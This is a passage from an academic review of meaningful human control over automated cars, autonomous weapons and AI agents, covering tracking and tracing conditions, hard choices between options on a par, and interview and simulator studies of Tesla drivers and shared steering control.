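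Veluwenkamp has the simplest way of separating the interests a system should respond to from the question of who controls it. The car should respond to the victim's injuries, but this has no bearing on who is in control. The same is true of a patient in an ambulance or a child at a crossing. A designer who adopts this view can include anyone's interests among the reasons a system should respond to, without first asking whether that person is fit to be responsible for the system.

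### Norms that nobody endorses

Anyone who holds the broadest view must also explain whose reasons a car tracks when it obeys a norm. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that norms reflect the intentions of policymakers or even of society as a whole. They mention that this raises the question of whether groups can have intentions of their own, but leave it aside for lack of space.

It matters because a group can adopt a norm that none of its members supports. Suppose a road authority has a board of three people, which approves platooning if the brakes are reliable, the drivers have enough training and the motorway is suitable. The board votes on each requirement separately:

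| | Brakes reliable? | Drivers trained? | Motorway suitable? | Would approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Board's majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each requirement passes by two votes to one, so the board approves platooning, although every member thinks it should not. The approval seems to belong to the board itself. If only individuals could have reasons, the platoons on that motorway would reflect nobody's judgement that they should be there. The board can withdraw its approval, and the platoons would then have to stop. We would use the same sort of evidence to show that a lorry responds to its driver.

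An old law can have a holder for the same reason. The legislature can still repeal it, even if the legislators who passed it are dead and their successors have never thought about it. A car tracks the legislature's reasons if somebody would update its software after a repeal. Otherwise, it follows the text of a law that may no longer reflect what anyone wants.

Customs are harder to assign to anyone, because no institution can repeal them. Drivers on the motorway may make room for joining lorries only because each thinks the others expect it, even if they all privately consider the custom foolish. A car that makes room still responds to something human, the drivers' expectations of each other. But no particular person could change the custom by changing their mind, and there is no one to hold responsible for it. A car can track a custom without that making anyone its controller.

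An institution that has reasons may still fail the tracing condition, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say at least one human being must meet. A board is not a human being, and perhaps none of its three members knows enough about platooning. In that case, we would still have to find someone at the road authority, or elsewhere, who does.

### Pilots, planners and armies

Institutions have an even larger role in war. In *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, Umbrello (2021) argues that the debate has focused too much on the individual who operates a weapon. He combines two levels of control. At the operational level, an armed force plans a mission and chooses its weapons. At the design level, engineers make the weapon responsive to the relevant people's reasons.

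For the operational level, he relies on Merel Ekelhof's study of an ordinary air strike. Before take-off, the pilot is briefed on the target's description and coordinates, the estimated harm to civilians, the choice of weapons, the intended point of impact and the weather forecast. The target is a military compound on a rainy, overcast night. The pilot cannot see it, so he relies on the onboard systems and the earlier planning. The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound, the computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the bomb steers itself by GPS.

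Umbrello concludes that although the pilot flies the aircraft and releases the weapon, he lacks the understanding that would make his control meaningful. Horowitz and Scharre, by contrast, thought that a fighter pilot has meaningful control even when he fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. Umbrello attributes control to the armed force as a whole, which he calls a "supraindividual agent". Various people within it assess the target, the law and the likely harm, and each has a different degree of control. He therefore suggests that replacing the pilot with an autonomous system in such a mission would make little difference.

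It would make some difference, because a pilot can still refuse to release the bomb. On a clear night, he might notice that a convoy of ambulances had arrived at the compound since the briefing. Umbrello's argument works best when all the important information is available in advance and the person on the spot can add nothing. He acknowledges that these conditions are less likely to hold for weapons on the ground, because their circumstances may change after deployment. Planning may not provide enough control over those weapons, so more depends on their design.

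He also argues that each level needs the other. Commanders need to understand how a weapon behaves to choose it responsibly, and engineers need to know how armed forces plan attacks to make it respond to the commanders' intentions. He therefore wants people who plan operations to join the design teams. This requirement is useful even to someone who doubts that an army can be a controller, because it gives the design teams both technical and operational knowledge.

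Umbrello tests the combination on an autonomous weapon that kills civilians. If the planners had predicted the deaths and judged them proportionate, the deaths can be traced back to that decision. If the weapon kills many more than the planners accepted, investigators should ask whether its designers made it as responsive as possible to the relevant people's intentions. If they did not, the weapon was not under meaningful human control and its use was unlawful. (The published sentence reads "was under", but the argument requires "was not under".)

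However, treating the armed force as a single agent can hide a gap. Umbrello says that a military institution, or even a state, may understand a weapon that is opaque to the soldier using it. But in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, the programmers understood the weapon and the commanders accepted responsibility for it, while nobody did both. If the programmers are part of the army, one could truthfully say that the army does both, but still no person would meet the tracing condition.

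Mecacci and Santoni de Sio leave room for the same mistake when they restate the condition as requiring the same "(group of) persons" to have both kinds of understanding. This is harmless if the group's members share what they know. But if each knows only their own part, calling them a group doesn't solve the problem, because no member has both kinds of understanding. Umbrello's proposal to put planners on design teams would help, provided that at least one person comes away with both.

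### How many people can share responsibility

If a driver, a manufacturer, a regulator and a pedestrian all control a car, each may seem to have only a small share of the responsibility. The weights in Suryana's scoring method are divided in this way, since adding an agent leaves less weight for the others. Mecacci and colleagues encourage this view of responsibility when they describe engineers and policymakers as "partially" responsible.

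Blame does not have to add up to a fixed total, though. If two people together push a parked car into a canal, each can be fully to blame, and a third person who helps does not make the first two less guilty. But a court may divide the cost of the car among them, so adding controllers can reduce what each has to pay without reducing how much each is to blame.

In practice, people may take less care if they expect someone else to notice a problem. A following driver in a platoon may trust the leader, who may trust the software, whose engineers may assume that both drivers are watching. Nobody then checks the route, even though each of them is a controller in somebody's view. The designated-driver view avoids this by making one person answerable, though that person may have been unable to prevent the harm.

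The value of a longer list of controllers also depends on who is added. Counting the company that makes the system as a controller makes it harder for the company to shift all the blame to its customers, while counting the pedestrian gives it one more person to blame.

It is safer to divide control decision by decision. Calvert, Johnsen and George describe an automated car that gets stuck behind double-parked cars because it does not cross solid lines. A traffic management centre can permit it to cross that one time, with due regard for safety. The person who gives permission would be responsible for that decision, and the maker would remain responsible for how the car carries it out. They also recommend that manufacturers, road authorities and regulators work through such cases together beforehand, asking who would be responsible if something went wrong.

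In the platoon, the lead driver would be accountable for skipping the exit, and the manufacturer for building lorries that followed him without checking where their own drivers wanted to go.

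## When reasons conflict or do not settle what to do

People can agree that the lead driver chose the platoon's route without settling which exit he should have taken. They normally decide such questions by comparing the reasons for each option. Kozlovski argues that this comparison can fail even when nobody has overlooked anything, because the reasons may show neither that one option is better nor that the options are equally good. He calls this reasons underdetermination. He thinks it is common and that three leading proposals for the tracking condition cannot deal with it.

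### Conflicts, ties and underdetermined choices

Kozlovski works within comparativism, the view that the relative strength of the reasons for and against each option determines whether a choice is rational. A rational person ought to choose the better option, or pick one at random if two are equally good. The comparison always needs a standard, such as taste when comparing sushi with pizza, because an option can't be better without being better in some respect.

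Reasons can conflict without making a decision hard. If a passenger is in a hurry and a child is on the crossing, there is a reason to drive on and a reason to brake, but the car should obviously brake because the child's safety matters so much more. If a car has to choose between two identical parking spaces, the reasons for each are equally strong, so it can take either.

Joseph Raz thought that many choices fit neither description. In his example, a person has to commit irrevocably to a career in law or as a clarinettist. Suppose neither career is better. Raz thought nobody could seriously suggest that the two have exactly the same value. He called such options "incommensurate", and believed that reason usually permits several options without requiring any of them.

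A test separates these choices from ties. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, sets it out as follows, where A+ is a slightly improved version of A:

- A+ is better than A.
- If A and B are equally good, A+ must also be better than B.
- So if A+ is not better than B, A and B were not equally good.

Suppose the law firm offers the undecided musician a slightly higher salary. If the two careers had been equally good, the raise would settle the matter. He will probably still be undecided, which suggests that the careers were not equally good.

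| | How the options compare | What a slight improvement to one option does | What to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict that weighing resolves | One is better | Usually nothing | The better option |
| Tie | They are equally good | Makes that option better | Either, at random |
| Underdetermination | Neither is better and they are not equal | May leave the choice open | The comparison does not determine it |

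The test cannot rule out ignorance, because someone who doesn't know which career is better would also remain undecided after a small raise. A minority of philosophers, called epistemicists, think that all hard choices are cases of ignorance. Wang disagrees, using Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. Even if the student could predict exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare, he would still find the choice hard. An epistemicist can reply that the student would know the facts but not how much each one matters.

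### Comparing without a common unit

Kozlovski distinguishes underdetermination from incommensurability, the lack of a common unit of measurement. (Wang uses "incommensurable" for what Kozlovski calls underdetermined.) We can compare the volumes of two cylinders precisely, because a formula gives both in the same unit. Justice has no such unit, but we can still say that an immigration policy that rejects applicants because of their names is less just than one with fair and unbiased quotas. Incommensurability therefore does not by itself prevent comparison, and a choice between incommensurable options can be easy.

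Philosophers disagree about why reasons sometimes fail to settle a choice. Raz thought our values are incompletely defined, so nothing determines exactly how much each consideration contributes to them. Others think "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Ruth Chang, a philosopher of law at Oxford, thinks two options can also be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she accepts that two lengths or weights must be equal or one must be greater, but denies that this holds for values. Options on a par are comparable but differ in kind, like a dull life with financial security and an exciting one with very little money.

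Unlike equal options, options that are on a par cannot always be placed in an ordinary ranking. The clarinet career can be on a par with the law career both before and after the raise, even though the raise makes the law career better. A ranking that tied the clarinet career with both versions of the law career would also have to tie those two versions with each other, so it could not show that the law career is better after the raise.

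### Kozlovski's objection to the three proposals

Kozlovski first considers Veluwenkamp's proposal that systems should track only good reasons. He replies that good reasons often leave a choice open. There are good reasons to become a lawyer and good reasons to become a clarinettist, and excluding bad reasons does not help anyone choose between the two careers. This shows that the proposal is incomplete, not that it is wrong, since Veluwenkamp set out to say which kind of reason counts.

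A moral operational design domain, which fixes a system's moral limits in advance, excludes more reasons, but Kozlovski points out that those that remain may still not determine what to do. For instance, a driverless taxi that must stay at least 1.5 metres from cyclists may be able to either pass one or wait. A domain can handle some of these cases by specifying who decides. For example, it can let the passenger choose between two safe routes without ranking them.

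Kozlovski finds Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's proximity scale more promising, because a system could use it to rank reasons. He thinks this would work if each reason had a numerical proximity value that the system could use to calculate which reasons matter more. But designers would then have to invent a unit of measurement that may not correspond to anything in morality.

Kozlovski illustrates the problem with a mutiny, in which soldiers rebel over unpaid wages, poor conditions or extended service. Commanders have responded to mutinies in many ways, from negotiation to executions. The officer in charge has to consider what the soldiers did, the state of the unit and the timing, and has to balance justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski finds it absurd to think that software advising the officer could give each factor a precise weight and calculate the best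 response. He argues that more information or computing power would not help, because several responses are valid and no calculation can show that one is best.

The variety of past responses is weak evidence for this, since some of those commanders may simply have been wrong. Executing men who rebelled over unpaid wages was arguably a mistake, and an adviser that ruled it out would be useful. The example is more convincing with two responses that both seem defensible. Suppose the officer will pay the wages and either pardon everyone or imprison the leaders for a month. If he cannot decide, learning that a pardon would get the men back to work an hour sooner would hardly settle the matter. The two responses therefore do not seem to be tied, although he may still not know which is better.

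Kozlovski also sees a hint of underdetermination in Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's remark that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track. But disagreement does not establish underdetermination, since people can disagree about a question that has a right answer. Underdetermination is also possible without disagreement. Wang imagines ethics experts who share all their values and are certain that no single set of precise weights for them is correct.

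Underdetermination probably does not make tracking impossible either. Kozlovski says that a system must identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and decide what to do on that basis rather than arbitrarily. No system could do this when the reasons do not determine an answer. But a person who becomes a clarinettist out of love for music is surely responding to reasons, even though she could reasonably have chosen law. A system could likewise count as tracking reasons if it always chose an acceptable option and would have chosen differently had that option become unacceptable. This weaker standard fits the theory of responsibility behind the tracking condition, which requires only a capacity to respond to reasons. It does not settle who should choose among the acceptable options.

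### Whether a ranking avoids the objection

Kozlovski's objection to the proximity scale depends on the scale being cardinal, so that its numbers show how far apart reasons are. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that proximity is "not meant to be an absolute value" and that only the relative position of reasons matters. This makes the scale ordinal, so it ranks reasons without showing how far apart they are. The cardinal reading has some support, because they also say that designers need "an appropriate unit of measure" and call proximity the main variable of their algorithm.

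Kozlovski replies, in effect, that the algorithm must measure reasons against each other to find the most proximal one. This requires only ranking them, just as a teacher can find the tallest child in a class by standing the children back to back, without a ruler. The objection that reasons have no common unit therefore does not apply to an ordinal scale.

Ranking reasons does not escape underdetermination if a reason's position is meant to show its strength. A complete ranking must place one of any two reasons higher or give them the same place, so it cannot represent parity. Designers could instead use a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. Baum and colleagues' 2026 account of AI agents, which cites Kozlovski, draws on the philosopher John Horty's work, which orders reasons in this way. Horty treats reasons as defaults that other reasons can defeat. For example, an agent may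 normally decline media requests on a researcher's behalf, but not when the journalist is also a long-standing collaborator. The agent can determine that the collaboration defeats the default without using numbers. A partial order can represent a hard choice accurately, but it does not determine which option the agent should choose.

A better defence of the scale is that closeness to behaviour does not measure a reason's weight. Kozlovski treats "proximity", "weight" and "importance" as interchangeable. Suppose a passenger plans to reach the hospital by eight. The plan is equally distant from the car's steering whether she is delivering flowers or visiting her dying father, but it matters far more if she is visiting her father. The scale can therefore order reasons by distance without implying anything about their strength.

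The drawback of this defence is that, if distance is not weight, distal reasons do not take priority because they are stronger. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two-rule algorithm, which lets distal reasons block proximal ones, is then only a rule of precedence. Such rules can avoid hard choices, as Wang says of theories that put moral principles in a strict order, such as John Rawls's. But under a strict order, the slightest reason of the higher kind defeats the weightiest reason of the lower kind. If the musician's wish for security belongs to a long-term plan and his love of playing is more immediate, the algorithm selects law school without giving him any reason to think that law is the better career.

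### What a single score conceals

The objection applies more directly to Suryana's method of scoring a car's possible manoeuvres, because its weights are supposed to represent how much people's reasons count. For any two manoeuvres, one total must be higher or the totals must be equal, so the method can't represent an underdetermined choice. Wang makes this point about automated driving in general, where planning software typically combines safety, comfort and progress into a single score, with weights that engineers adjust in test scenarios. Wang says nobody claims that these weights are a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear which risks.

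In the invented example of a car behind a cyclist, three sets of weights with the same order of priority each made a different manoeuvre win. These are the totals:

| Weights (cyclist, policymaker, driver) | Stay behind | Narrow pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 0.605 | **0.715** | 0.690 |
| 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.595 | 0.600 | **0.645** |
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | **0.715** | 0.650 | 0.615 |

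Software that used any one of these sets of weights alone would classify the choice as easy. Wang suggests giving a system several sets, each representing a permissible way to balance its objectives. The system would prefer an option only if it ranked higher under every set. Here the rankings differ between sets, so the system would classify the choice as hard.

This arrangement also passes the test of slight improvement. If the wide pass scored 0.61 for the policymaker instead of 0.60, it would be better than before under all three sets of weights, but the sets would still rank different options first. The system can still rule options out. An even closer pass that scores 0.2 for the cyclist, compared with 0.4 for the narrow pass, and has the same other scores is worse than the narrow pass under every set.

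Wang presents this as a conceptual proposal and has not tested it. Engineers already have methods for dealing with uncertain weights, but those methods assume that a correct set of weights exists, whereas Wang allows that there may be none. Another method, Pareto optimisation, lists every option that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. This list doesn't separate hard choices from easy ones, since it could include a dangerously close pass that saves one second, which nobody would hesitate to reject.

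Somebody must still decide which weights are permissible. If we remove the last set from the table, both passes beat staying behind under each remaining set, and the system would determine that the car should overtake. But if the range of weights were too wide, the system would classify almost every choice as hard.

### Choosing one reading of a vague standard

Those who think hard choices result from vagueness often recommend precisification, which means choosing one precise reading of the vague standard. Whether Alex is balder than Bobby may depend on whether we count hairs or measure bare scalp, and the question has an answer once we choose one of these readings. For the car, designers could choose one row of the table, or decide that a "safe distance" means 1.5 metres.

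This makes a car predictable, treats similar cases alike, and gives an inspector something to test. But the choice of reading is arbitrary, since the other readings were just as legitimate, and the precise totals can make it look like a discovery. The problem is worse when the choice is repeated, because a driver who makes one narrow pass settles one hard choice, while a manufacturer that adopts the first row settles it the same way for every cyclist its cars meet.

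Choosing at random each time would spread the burden. Wang notes that randomisation is fast, needs few resources and is perhaps fair, but doubts that it is always appropriate. It would also make cars harder to predict on the road. If the epistemicists are right, one of the options may be better, and both methods could miss it because they choose arbitrarily.

### Committing to an option

Chang rejects the vagueness account. In her view, a person who faces options on a par can commit to one of them and so create a new reason to choose it. Someone who commits to music, for example, then has most reason to become a clarinettist. Chang thinks people shape who they are through such choices. A commitment can create a reason only when the person's other reasons leave the options on a par, so it cannot justify just any choice.

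This suits the tracking condition well. Once the person has made a commitment, the system has a reason to track, and it would act differently if she had committed to something else. But committing takes time, which a passenger approaching a cyclist may not have. She could make some commitments in advance, for example by telling the car that she would always rather wait than pass closely.

The system probably cannot make the commitment for her. Wang argues that no known technology lets an AI system revise its own objectives as people do, since even systems that modify their goals do so within a framework that people designed. Wang also doubts that we should want such systems, because they might adopt harmful objectives. Chang favours asking a person when a choice is hard. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a publicly funded project in which she aims to change how AI systems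 handle decisions that involve values.

### Declining to recommend

A system could also leave hard choices to people. The philosopher Bryce Goodman argues that AI systems should make no recommendation in such cases. Kozlovski objects that if hard choices are common, such a system will often be of little use. The objection is weaker if the system can still narrow the options. Software that advises the officer in the mutiny could rule out executions and explain the reasons for and against a pardon, without recommending it over a month in prison.

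Declining is much harder for a system that acts. Wang warns that handing every hard choice to a driver would defeat the purpose of automated driving and could be dangerous. In the cyclist case, the car may not be able to decline, because while it waits for an answer it stays behind the cyclist, which is one of the three options.

The system would also have to recognise which choices are underdetermined. Baum and colleagues propose that AI agents hand a decision back when they are uncertain, when a situation is new or when the stakes are high. These triggers are useful, but an agent can be certain of every relevant fact in a familiar situation and still face an underdetermined choice. Wang points out that measuring a model's uncertainty does not solve this problem, because uncertainty and ties can produce the same readings.

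### Explaining a choice that could have gone the other way

Underdetermination also makes it harder for people to answer for what a system recommends. Kozlovski imagines software that recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B, when either choice would have been reasonable. If the software mentions only A's age, the doctor knows that it did not rely on an obviously bad reason. This may be enough to decide whether anyone deserves blame, but it doesn't enable her to justify the choice to B, who has other factors in his favour. Kozlovski adds that a doctor who sees good reasons on both sides may be less inclined to challenge the recommendation, and may have less ownership of the decision.

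He concludes that the doctor needs clear information about the system's trade-offs. That is right, but if the reasons did not favor A over B, no explanation could show that A was the better choice. To explain the choice honestly, the doctor would say that both patients had good claims and then give the rule or commitment used to choose between them. If a hospital committee adopted the rule, the doctor can also tell B's family who chose it and how to challenge it.

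### Whose commitment it should be

Chang's theory concerns a single agent, often one deciding about her own life. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz's *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies it to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power. They argue that hard choices then become political. This seems right for the car and the cyclist. If the driver commits herself to arriving early, she may have a new reason to overtake, but her commitment gives the cyclist no reason to accept the risk.

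Different controllers can also make incompatible commitments. A driver may commit herself to the narrow pass while the road authority commits itself to keeping cars in their lane. If the original options were on a par, the original reasons don't determine whose commitment should prevail. People then have to decide who has authority over the choice, which depends on whom it affects. A passenger can reasonably choose between two equally safe routes by herself, but how closely cars may pass cyclists is better left to a public body that cyclists can vote for and complain to.

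The officer's authority in the mutiny has limits for the same reason. Suppose two officers judge soldiers who have done exactly the same thing, and one frees his soldiers because he has committed himself to mercy while the other imprisons his because he has committed himself to discipline. Each officer may have made a defensible choice that reflects his character, but the prisoners can fairly object that their punishment should not depend on their officer's character. An army could avoid this by committing to one policy in advance, although its officers would then have less freedom to respond to details that the policy left out.

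These problems are easier to handle when one person is in charge. Baum and colleagues describe a research leader whose student urgently needs her time on the day a funder expects a report. If neither obligation outweighs the other, she can decide which to put first and instruct her AI agent accordingly. Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person in charge because their analysis of responsibility does not readily extend to shared oversight. If the student and the funder could also instruct the agent, all three would first have to agree on who decides.

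## Whether tracking can be measured

Once people agree whose reasons a system should respond to, they need a way to find out whether it does. Researchers have studied this mainly in partly automated cars, where a driver supervises and can report when the car does something she does not want. For his dissertation, Suryana analysed interviews with Tesla drivers and helped run an experiment in a driving simulator. The results are informative about what drivers feel and do, but a driver's feeling of control is weak evidence that the car tracks the relevant reasons.

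Heikoop and colleagues had earlier tried to quantify control without observing any drivers. They extended their count of driving skills to level 3, where the car does all the driving under certain conditions but a person must take over when prompted. They estimated that this person uses 43 to 114 of the 128 skills of manual driving, depending on where the automation works, yet must be ready to drive as if there were no automation. They inferred from such mismatches that current automation fails the tracking condition, because the "covariance" between the driver's intentions and the car's behaviour breaks down.

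Covariance is worth looking for because it measures how far one thing changes along with another. But Heikoop and colleagues measured neither intentions nor the behaviour of any car, and they acknowledge that their framework is empirically untested. Mathematical descriptions of control, such as Calvert and Mecacci's, cannot replace observations of what a car does when people want different things.

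### Interviews with Tesla drivers

To study why drivers disengage the automation, Suryana analysed 99 of 103 interviews that other researchers had conducted, leaving out four in German. The drivers had access to Tesla's Autopilot and to Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, which can also make turns and change lanes off the highway. Both are level 2 systems, which the driver has to supervise. The interviewers found participants, mostly in North America, through Tesla groups on social media and through referrals, and spoke to each for 78 minutes on average. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) records that they asked when drivers felt safe or unsafe and how much they trusted the car, but the questions were not written to measure tracking.

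His first analysis, which also appeared as *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception*, concerned accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane. Software searched the transcripts for places where a word about safety or trust came soon after a word such as "brake". Suryana then judged from each passage whether the car had done what the driver wanted in that manoeuvre, and discussed his judgements with his co-authors. If it had, he counted the driver's reasons as tracked. Adding up his counts for the four tasks gives these totals, which are numbers of instances, not of drivers:

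| What the driver reported | Reasons tracked | Reasons not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Drivers felt unsafe only when the car failed to do what they wanted, but they often felt safe even then. One driver said the car sometimes slowed down too late for stop signs, but they braked themselves and never felt unsafe. Another kept a foot on the accelerator to override any sudden braking. Feeling safe therefore depends partly on how easily a driver can correct the car.

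The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single remark can count toward both columns. For example, a driver might say that the car brakes at the wrong moment and that this feels unsafe. Some link between tracking and feeling safe was therefore bound to appear.

In some cases, the car clearly acted for or against the driver's reasons. It braked faster than the driver could have when the vehicle in front stopped suddenly, or it failed to speed up with the surrounding traffic. Other cases are harder to classify. One driver described how Autopilot moved into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. Suryana counted this as a failure to track the driver's reasons, because the car had not done what the driver expected. But if the driver wanted to save time, the car had responded to a good reason the driver could not yet see.

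Another driver distrusted the car because it would slam on the brakes when it detected a pedestrian on a crossing. Suryana counted this as a failure too. The braking may have been needlessly harsh, but the pedestrian might well have approved of it, and nobody interviewed any pedestrians.

### The verdict on Tesla's systems

In a second analysis of the same interviews, Suryana considered what the driver and the manufacturer expected of four safety features: emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping. He counted the manufacturer's expectations as met if a driver's account of a feature matched Tesla's published description, and the driver's expectations as met if the driver felt safe or trusted the feature.

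| What a driver described | Manufacturer's expectations | Driver's expectations |
|---|---|---|
| The car braked for a vehicle that had stopped suddenly, which the driver had not noticed | Met | Met |
| The car warned of a collision with a vehicle that was turning about 200 metres ahead | Met | Not met |
| The car stayed in its lane but came too close to parked vehicles | Met | Not met |
| The car braked for an obstacle that was not there | Not met | Not met |
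| Sunlight blinded a camera that monitors the blind spot | Not met | Not met |

Blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping satisfied both parties in over 80 per cent of instances. Drivers never spoke well of a feature that had failed to work as Tesla described. They sometimes disliked features that did work as described, so a car that meets its specification may not do what its driver wants.

However, both columns rely on what drivers said. Comparing a driver's memory with Tesla's website can show whether a feature works as advertised, but not what Tesla's engineers were trying to achieve. Suryana also replaces "reasons" with "expectations" in this analysis, and an expectation can be a mere prediction. A driver who has learned that the car brakes late at stop signs expects late braking but doesn't want it.

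Suryana assessed tracing using Tesla's instructions, which tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, stay alert, be ready to act and accept responsibility. Thirty-nine drivers said they kept both hands on the wheel, and 13 said they kept one hand on it. Many were less careful with Autopilot than with FSD Beta because they trusted Autopilot more. One described resting both hands under the wheel on the highway and jiggling it whenever the car displayed a reminder. Drivers still accepted that they were responsible, and one expected to lose in court if he blamed Autopilot for an accident.

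Suryana concludes that neither system fully satisfies the requirements of meaningful human control. The cars failed to track safety expectations in bad weather, on poorly marked roads and when they braked for no reason. Tracing was weaker because drivers who trusted the automation became less ready to intervene, even though they knew they were responsible. The interviews date from 2023 or earlier, so the conclusion applies to the software of that time.

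He admits that the verdict was predictable, because Tesla gives drivers all the formal responsibility without letting them see how the system makes decisions. In one of the propositions that accompany the dissertation, he says that nobody will ever hear that a system is "fully under meaningful human control". If he is right, no car fully satisfies the requirements, so the verdict does not set Tesla's apart, and a regulator needs to know how much control is enough. The comparison between the two systems is more useful, because it suggests that more reliable automation can leave its supervisor less prepared for a failure.

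The drivers' lapses also do not prove that tracing fails, because the tracing condition requires at least one suitable person, who could be an engineer at Tesla. Suryana assessed the drivers because Tesla makes them responsible, so his evidence shows that Tesla has assigned responsibility to people who often don't supervise as instructed.

### The simulator experiment

Interviews depend on what drivers remember and choose to mention. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, by Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, describes an experiment that recorded drivers' behaviour as well as their opinions. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, were students and researchers from Delft. They wore a virtual-reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel that could push against their hands. The simulated car had no pedals and drove at a constant 50 km/h on a country road,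 where participants had to steer past slower vehicles while avoiding oncoming traffic.

The researchers compared two ways of dividing the steering between the driver and the automation:

- In haptic shared control, both can turn the wheel at the same time, and the driver feels the automation's force.
- In traded control, the automation lets go as soon as the driver applies more than a small force (0.2 newton metres), and gradually takes over again once the driver has stopped for more than a second.

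Each participant drove once without automation and then four times in each mode, in random order. On every automated drive, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect him. The researchers had told participants that the system might cause collisions and that they needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

After each drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five came from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' properties of systems under meaningful human control. Three of these concerned shared understanding, which supports tracking: whether the car understood the driver's intentions, whether the driver understood the car, and whether they worked towards the same goal. Another was about whether the driver had sufficient control, and the fifth was about whether the driver felt responsible, which concerns tracing. The other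 two statements covered safety and trust. The researchers asked nothing about the moral operational design domain because it was the same in both modes.

They also calculated eight behavioural measures for which they had made predictions. One of these was conflict, which occurs when the driver and the automation turn the wheel in opposite directions. If T_d is the driver's turning force and T_a the automation's, and both exceed the 0.2 threshold, then

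conflict = −(T_d × T_a)

whenever the two forces have opposite signs. For example, if the driver applies 1.5 newton metres to the left and the automation 1 to the right, conflict is 1.5.

The researchers expected shared control to produce quicker, smoother and more frequent corrections. The table gives each difference in standard deviations, which measure it relative to the usual variation between drives.

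| Measure | Traded control compared with shared control | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time when the car swerved | 1.33 longer | < 0.001 |
| Number of takeovers | 1.37 fewer | < 0.001 |
| Greatest steering force | 0.57 higher | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time to a collision with the motorcycle | 0.35 shorter | 0.03 |
| Conflict | No clear difference | 0.42 |
| Steering reversals | No clear difference | 0.99 |
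| Jerkiness of the car's path | No clear difference | 0.36 |
| Distance from the automation's path | No clear difference | 0.48 |

The first four results fit the predictions, but the two largest differences should be interpreted with caution. The researchers identified a driver's reaction by the start of conflict in shared control and by the automation's loss of authority in traded control. They also counted takeovers differently in the two modes. Some of the difference between the modes may therefore come from these definitions.

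Participants also rated shared control higher for having sufficient control, understanding the car, working together with it, safety and trust. These comparisons were exploratory, meaning the researchers had not predicted the differences and regard them as suggestions for further study. The modes did not clearly differ in how well drivers felt the car understood them or how responsible they felt.

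### Feeling understood by a fixed path

The researchers made 15 predictions about how behaviour would relate to the ratings and confirmed one, that drivers would feel less understood by the car when there was more conflict (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). With 15 tests at the usual 5 per cent level, about one false positive would be likely even if none of the links were real. This result is still significant after a simple correction, which divides 0.05 by 15 and so requires p below about 0.003.

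Low conflict was not a sign of tracking in this experiment, because the automation followed a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand and did not adapt to the driver's intentions. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* acknowledges that the car did not truly understand any of the drivers. A driver who happened to want the recorded path would have felt little resistance and could have given the car a high score, but the car would have steered the same way if she had wanted a different path.

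The car as a whole responded to drivers as long as they steered, but the automation did not track the plan behind their steering. The 2016 Tesla crash exposed the same gap when a driver stopped steering.

The rating for sufficient control is no more reliable as evidence. The researchers expected drivers to feel more in control when they reacted quickly, but drivers felt more in control when they reacted later (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). This result is not significant after correction for 15 tests, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, it could be because drivers who feel in control become complacent and pay less attention. The researchers doubt this because shared control had both the higher ratings and the quicker reactions. However, their statistical model allowed for the difference between modes, so complacency could still explain the pattern within each mode. They also suggest that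 late reactions require larger corrections, which may feel more like control. On either explanation, a designer who maximised this rating might make the car more dangerous.

The level of conflict also doesn't show whether the driver or the car is right. In the experiment, the driver was right because the car was heading for a motorcyclist. But suppose a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a motorcycle in her blind spot, and the car pushes the wheel back. Conflict is high because the car is responding to a good reason she has missed. The researchers recommend studying cases like this, where the automation performs better than the driver.

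### Why steering data do not reveal responsibility

Suryana concludes that behavioural data can capture aspects of tracking during particular events, but that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. Such data can plausibly help with tracking, because when a driver pushes against the automation, the recording shows exactly when and how strongly her steering differed from the car's. The experiment provides limited support for this, because the researchers added up conflict over a whole drive before comparing it with the ratings, and so did not test whether a driver felt misunderstood at the moment of conflict. They suggest that future studies examine shorter periods.

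A better argument for the claim about tracing is that two drivers can turn the wheel at the same moment and with the same force, one because she knows she would have to answer for hitting the motorcyclist and the other by reflex. Their steering data would be identical. The researchers predicted that drivers would feel more responsible when they took over more often or moved further from the automation's path, but found no evidence of either. With only 24 participants, they could have missed a weak link.

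Drivers' written answers after the experiment were more helpful because they gave explanations that steering data could not have shown. One driver felt less responsible when shared control forced a movement on them, and also when they knew the car could finish a manoeuvre without their help. Others said they felt more responsible because they did not trust the system.

Drivers rated their responsibility highly in both modes, perhaps because the researchers had told them to intervene. Such a rating can show that a driver accepts responsibility, but not that she could prevent the accident she would have to answer for. It also does not show whether investigators could trace an outcome to the person whose decision led to it. That would require records of who designed the system, what its designers knew and what they told the driver.

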